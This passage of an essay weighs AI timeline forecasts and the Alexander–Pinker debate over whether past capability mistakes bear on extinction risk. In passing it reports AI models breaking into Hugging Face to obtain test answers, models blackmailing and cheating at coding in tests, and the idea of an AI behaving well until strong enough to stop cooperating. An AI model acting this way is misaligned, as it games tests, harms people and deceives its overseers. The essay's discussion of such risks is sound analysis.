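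The forecasts soon moved earlier again. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave mid-2028 for the same milestone. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier and stopped relying only on METR's time horizons, because nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need. The update also regraded *AI 2027* and found the world moving 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario.

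The biggest change came in November, after METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the forecasters' change of mind, METR estimated that a combined test score for Anthropic's models had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, 1.9 times the earlier rate of 15. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, this would mean that the use of AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

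In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrived at 1.7, which they said put reality five months *ahead* of *AI 2027*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Such an AI would be so good at research that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given a chance of under 4% that progress would accelerate this much by November. They had overestimated the pace of progress in 2025 and then underestimated it in 2026.

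This is a dramatic revision to base largely on one report. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, its estimate of the speed-up ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, and at the bottom of that range there is hardly any acceleration to explain. The 80% figure is a guess, as METR says, and the public version of the report leaves out the evidence that extra computing power was not the cause. One of the forecasters' own methods gives February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, while another, based on how much faster staff say AI makes them, gives mid-2028.

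Other people who fear AI noticed the risk of overreacting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He added that anyone who needed METR's report to believe the companies' statements about their pace should have changed their mind months earlier.

### How far they were from the researchers

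Cotra and Kokotajlo both expected powerful AI to arrive well before the average researcher expected it. The forecasts used similar but not identical milestones, so the gaps are approximate.

| Forecast | Median date | Nearest expert figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | About 2050 | 2060 (2022 survey) | 10 years earlier |
| Cotra, 2022 | About 2040 | 2060 (2022 survey) | 20 years earlier |
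| Kokotajlo, April 2025 | 2028 | 2047 (2023 survey) | 19 years earlier |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | About 2027 or 2028 | 2050 (2026 panel) | More than 20 years earlier |

Judging by progress so far, Cotra's 2020 forecast was too slow, and her 2022 revision probably was too. The surveyed researchers expected AI even later, so their forecasts look further off than hers. Kokotajlo slightly underestimated chatbot progress in 2021, *AI 2027* overestimated progress in 2025, and when he then moved his dates later, he underestimated progress again.

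These two forecasters are unusually prominent, and others who worry about extinction have been more cautious. Anthropic has predicted that AI will match Nobel prizewinners in most fields by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%. The writer of a later Redwood Research post on software tasks had expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025, but partway through the year began to expect it to be much faster. The original forecast was too slow, though it came from someone who already expected rapid progress.

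All these judgments could still change. If progress stalled next year and human-level AI arrived in 2050, Cotra's first forecast would look very accurate, her revision would look hasty, and Kokotajlo would have been wrong by more than 20 years.

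## What a past mistake about capabilities says about risk

The last step of the charge is that people who were wrong about what AI could do deserve less trust on its dangers. One can draw three different inferences from such a mistake. The first is that a failed forecast is a sign of poor judgement in general. The second is that if the forecast came from a mistaken theory of intelligence, anything else the person derived from that theory is suspect too. The third is that AI must be more dangerous because it has turned out to be more capable, regardless of how reliable the person is. Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker publicly argued over all three in autumn 2026.

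In this quarrel, the accuser is Alexander, who fears AI and co-wrote *AI 2027*. Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has doubted extinction scenarios in print since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. On 20 September Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he thinks such debates reward zingers more than truth. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the one in which an AI told to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material.

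### The statements Alexander quotes

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that with each new GPT model, Pinker had seemed to find it implausible that AI would get any more intelligent. He dates the first such statement to 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022, Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 failed at problems such as adding one trophy to two, and Pinker guessed that larger models would keep making such blunders. In 2023, Pinker noted that ChatGPT couldn't work out whether someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in between, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Alexander answers that GPT-4 could add the trophies, and that an OpenAI model slightly beyond GPT-6 had recently solved Navier–Stokes, the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow.

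The originals from 2022 and 2023 are milder than Alexander's summary. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), Pinker's sentence continues, "but it will improve." Alexander omits those words, which contradict the view he attributes to Pinker. Pinker also predicted that human feedback would make the blunders rarer but never eliminate them, and the mug-counting errors of 2026 suggest he was right.

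Pinker's 2022 essay appeared on the blog of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) presents the question as whether every larger model would avoid the blunders critics had found in the one before. Pinker wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it," and explained why his main argument would hold even if he was wrong. He also admitted that GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what such a network could do.

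That leaves two forecast errors, both made with moderate confidence. Larger models stopped making most of those blunders, and the length of tasks they can finish, as measured by METR, has grown exponentially. But Pinker reported ChatGPT's answer about the living woman accurately, and neither statement contradicted a result established at the time.

These errors are a reason to discount Pinker's next guess about what larger models will fail to do. They are much weaker evidence about his judgement on other subjects, as Aaronson's own record suggests. New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) quotes Aaronson as saying that he "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He knew of Ray Kurzweil's idea that human-level AI would emerge once computers matched the brain's processing power, but thought it one of the stupidest he'd ever heard. He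 used to say that somebody would still have to work out what to do with that power, which could take centuries.

Aaronson's mistake was at least as large as Pinker's, yet by June 2022 he was taking a year away from quantum computing to work on AI safety at OpenAI. A missed forecast is therefore no stronger a reason to dismiss Pinker's calm than to dismiss Aaronson's concern. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, people's accuracy also had almost no relation to how much risk they saw, though the tournament covered many subjects besides AI.

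Yudkowsky's forecast of a nanotechnology disaster failed, but Shariatmadari (2025) writes in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* that "you can be overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right". A poor record is a reason to give less weight to someone's unexplained opinion, but when they have published their reasons, readers can check those instead.

### Pinker's theory of intelligence

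The argument that a mistaken theory casts doubt on conclusions about risk applies more strongly to Pinker, because he derived his conclusion from his theory of intelligence. In the 2022 essay that Aaronson published, Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. He argues that there are therefore as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that "general intelligence" is a meaningless idea. He concludes that there will be no all-powerful superintelligence and no existential threat, "just better and better gadgets".

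The theory led him to expect specialised machines. He asked who would care whether the best automatic driver was also a good babysitter. But the largest gains since then have come from general-purpose language models.

Alexander connects this to *g*, psychologists' name for the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Alexander says the AI models best at translation are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills.

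Pinker had already accepted that *g* exists in people. He compared it to horsepower, which is a meaningful number but doesn't explain how a car moves. The comparison supports Alexander's argument more than Pinker's, because a buyer can use horsepower to predict which car will be faster without knowing anything about engines.

However, Pinker took his doubt about larger models from Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, not from his own definition of intelligence. They argued that language models have no model of the world and that huge amounts of training text can at best make up for this. Someone can give up that claim and keep the rest of Pinker's position, including his argument that no mind can know more about the world than observation and experiment allow.

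Aaronson tested that argument with a thought experiment. He imagined a computer simulation of Albert Einstein's brain that runs a thousand times faster than the original, along with similar copies of other great scientists and writers. He thought they would quickly become the main intellectual force on Earth, and that this was enough to call them superintelligent.

Pinker gave two reasons why a thousandfold speedup would achieve less than it seems. The first is that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of theories to search, a machine that is a thousand times faster can search only about ten bits further. Aaronson answered this objection by pointing out that the simulated Einstein would already have the real one's talent for skipping nearly all of the search, so the extra speed would multiply that talent.

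Pinker's other reason is better. Faster thinking doesn't speed up a particle accelerator, a space probe or a clinical trial. If such experiments take up a tenth of the time in some science and thinking takes up the rest, making the thinking a thousand times faster would make the whole process only about ten times faster. That would still fit a decade of research into a year. The limit also varies between fields, since some work, such as mathematics or breaking into computers, needs no laboratory.

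Pinker has good grounds for saying that no machine will be omniscient, but Alexander's argument doesn't depend on omniscience. A machine could outperform people at most things even if it had to wait for the results of its experiments. Alexander expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6, as GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and sees no good reason for progress to level off just before it reaches human ability.

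### From ability to danger

Even if Alexander is right about all of this, it doesn't follow that AI will kill anyone. Capability is only one part of the risk, which can be estimated by multiplying three chances: that AI becomes capable enough to destroy humanity, that such an AI would act against people, and that their defences would then fail. The invented numbers below show how two people might respond if the events of 2026 raised their estimate of the first chance from 10% to 80%.

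| | AI is capable enough | It acts against people | Defences fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person, before | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1% |
| Worried person, after | 80% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Calm person, before | 10% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.005% |
| Calm person, after | 80% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.04% |

Both people should now think the risk is eight times higher than they did before, but their estimates still differ by a factor of 200 because they never disagreed about capability. Someone who already put the first chance at 90% can't raise it much, so the gains of 2026 should change the estimates of sceptics about AI's abilities more than those of extinction-risk advocates. The other two chances may also change as AI improves, since a more capable system might be better at hiding what it is doing or at understanding what people want from it.

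Much of Pinker's case concerns the middle column. In 2022 he argued that goals have to be built into a system, and that people who expect an intelligent tool to develop an "alpha-male lust for domination" are extrapolating from humans. In November 2026, on the podcast introduced by *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), he was still asking whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. If he is right that it doesn't, his mistakes about GPT-4 hardly matter.

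But an AI can do harm without seeking power. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so to get the answers to a test. Pinker had mocked theorists who worry about the side effects of giving a machine one simple goal, and the break-in was a small, real example of such a side effect. It shows that a capable system may commit a crime in pursuit of a narrow goal, but it is much weaker evidence that one would kill everybody.

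Pinker also complains that the pessimists add "one dubious assumption after another" to a long abstract argument, in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes with approval. Long arguments do become less likely to hold with each added assumption. Five independent assumptions that are each 70% likely have a 17% chance of all being true. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain of doom, but a 17% chance of extinction would hardly be preposterous.

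It is also close to what Alexander believes. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, his reply of 23 November, Pinker (2026) notes that Alexander put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at one in five in one essay and one in three in another. According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a mock letter in the novelist's voice, Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points". The gap between Alexander's two figures supports the joke, and nobody has a record of past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a rate. Yet "preposterous" also expresses a very low probability, which is even harder to check.

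Pinker opens his reply with the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI releases biological weapons and drones hunt down the survivors. He remarks that 2027 is only about six weeks away. When it was published, *AI 2027* gave that year as the most likely one for extremely powerful AI to arrive. The deaths in the passage Pinker quotes come in mid-2030, so a quiet 2027 would count against the scenario's timing without settling whether the danger is real.

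Pinker accepts that AI is dangerous in other ways. In 2022 he listed mass unemployment, software that sorts people unfairly and systems that deceive people, and he expected each to need its own policies and patches, as falls, fires and drownings do. For these dangers, greater capability fairly directly implies greater risk. A model that can do a week of someone's work, for example, threatens more jobs than GPT-3 did. According to Robbins, Pinker and Alexander both want AI regulated but not banned.

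### Testing the people who warn of extinction

One could make a similar complaint against extinction-risk advocates, whose theory also missed things. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) do so in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three have an interest in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company. They write that the company's critics say its work will destroy the world.

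Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives an AI preferences nobody chose, much as evolution gave people a taste for ice cream. They think a powerful enough AI would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution is the wrong comparison. Evolution can act on a brain only through the genes, which hold none of what the animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every number in the network directly. They think a child's upbringing is a closer parallel. For example, someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will predictably condemn it too.

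Training gives developers finer control than evolution had. But upbringing is a less reassuring analogy than Barnett and colleagues suggest, because many people grow up to reject what their parents taught them.

The book's online appendix offers six kinds of evidence that AIs have alien drives, including Claude models blackmailing people in tests and cheating at coding, and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues point out that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all human behaviour. One reader replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that human preferences would be dangerous enough, because a superintelligent person with selfish aims could also cause a disaster. That is true, but it abandons part of the book's argument. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's preferences are almost certain to conflict with people's because those preferences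 could be practically anything. Conflict would be less likely if the preferences turned out to be roughly human.

The accusation in the essay's title is that the theory makes predictions only about future superintelligent AI, so nobody can test them before then. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way, and then declared both compatible with what they had always believed. Anyone can defend a suspicion this way. If a colleague brings cookies to the office, it could be a plot to poison everyone, and cookies that taste fine don't rule that out.

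Failing to foresee language models was an error about capability, like Yudkowsky's earlier doubts about neural networks, and it does not refute the book's argument about danger. The friendliness of chatbots is a more serious problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, because it concerns how trained systems behave. Their defenders reply that they always expected weak AI to follow instructions. This defence predates ChatGPT. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that AI might behave better and better as it got smarter, until it was strong enough to stop cooperating. Another commenter on the forum added that if a person can already describe how a model might deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry about future models that could carry out the plan.

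Logical arguments count as evidence for a risk, and engineers rely on them whenever they can't test something until it breaks. Good behaviour can't show which of two theories is right if both predict it. People who expect AI's behaviour to change only once it is strong enough need to look for other evidence in the meantime, such as models that act differently when given signs that nobody is watching, or signs of a hidden aim in a model's internal activity. If researchers looked hard for these in increasingly capable systems and kept finding nothing, the pessimists should become less worried, and it would help if they said in advance by how much.

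Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers will get only one try, because they can test their safety methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues' last argument is that power comes in degrees. Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and AIs will pass through a similar middle stage in which people can find and fix problems. OpenAI made its models far more controllable in this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

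How reassuring that is depends on how long the middle stage lasts. Developers could correct many generations of mistakes in 20 years, but might manage only one or two in six months. A forecast about capability does bear on risk here, because faster progress leaves less time to correct mistakes.

### A deadline in 2028

Valentine joined the community around LessWrong in 2011. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine's post from mid-2025, proposes that if January 2028 feels "basically like it does today", people should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. Valentine expected that by then they would say timelines had turned out a little longer but AGI was still just around the corner. The post compares this to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever without getting any higher.

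Valentine suggests that some people carry very early emotional pain and express it as dread about the world. He admits that this may be wrong, and that the danger they dread may be real. Even if this explained why someone finds the arguments for doom so gripping, it would have no bearing on whether those arguments are sound.

The condition on capabilities has already failed. After the gains of 2026, January 2028 would not look like mid-2025 even if all progress stopped tomorrow. But the post also words the test as whether there is more evidence of "increasing direness than of actual manifest doom". By that wording, 2026 is exactly what Valentine predicted, with more alarming reports and no catastrophe. Timelines also moved as predicted for a while, when Kokotajlo pushed his dates back during 2025.

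Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the deadline was wrong from the start. He said most people he knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, and he estimated that about 80% of registered predictions would be consistent with an uneventful 2028. Another commenter predicted that both sides would claim victory when the date came.

Habryka is right that survival until 2028 proves little. Valentine's request is still reasonable if each person applies it to their own forecast. Valentine also noticed that if *AI 2027* fails, its supporters could excuse the failure by saying that the warning changed what happened. They can avoid the suspicion that they are making excuses by saying beforehand what a successful warning would look like, for example a named company delaying a named model.

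### Accepting the gains without the timetable

In Dan Williams's account of "responsible AI scepticism", a sceptic begins by accepting what AI can already do. The sceptic also doesn't claim that AI is incapable of things it is clearly on track to do, or assume that human abilities depend on some mysterious process no machine could copy. Weeks after Alexander's letter, Williams counted Pinker as a responsible sceptic. Pinker's 2022 and 2023 statements mostly fit the description, because he hedged his doubts and admitted he was surprised.

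Williams doubts that AI will transform the world within a few years partly because extraordinary things rarely happen, so claims about them need extraordinary evidence. That is a sensible starting point, but it has a known weakness, which Aaronson illustrated with the pandemic. In February 2020, a serious person could say that extrapolating the number of infections gave an absurd result, so the extrapolation had to be wrong. By March it looked right. Aaronson thought the February attitude is often the better one, as it was with the Y2K computer bug, and in June 2022 he placed himself at about 26 February on AI. The superforecasters' low estimates for AI that same year show that people can hold the February attitude for too long.

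Because the sceptical arguments aren't decisive, Williams thinks the possibility that the other side is right should weigh heavily in collective decisions. A government can act on that possibility without believing any predicted date, much as a town builds flood defences without knowing when a flood will come.

Accepting the evidence of 2026 means accepting particular results, such as the Riemann proof, and giving up any argument which implied that they couldn't happen. It also means expecting further gains unless there is a specific reason to expect a limit. It doesn't require believing that a model understands its proof, that AI will do every job by 2030, or that it will kill people. Someone can accept every result and still put the risk of extinction at one in a thousand, as long as they base that estimate on an argument about the goals of AI systems or people's defences against them,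 rather than a hunch that the next model will disappoint.
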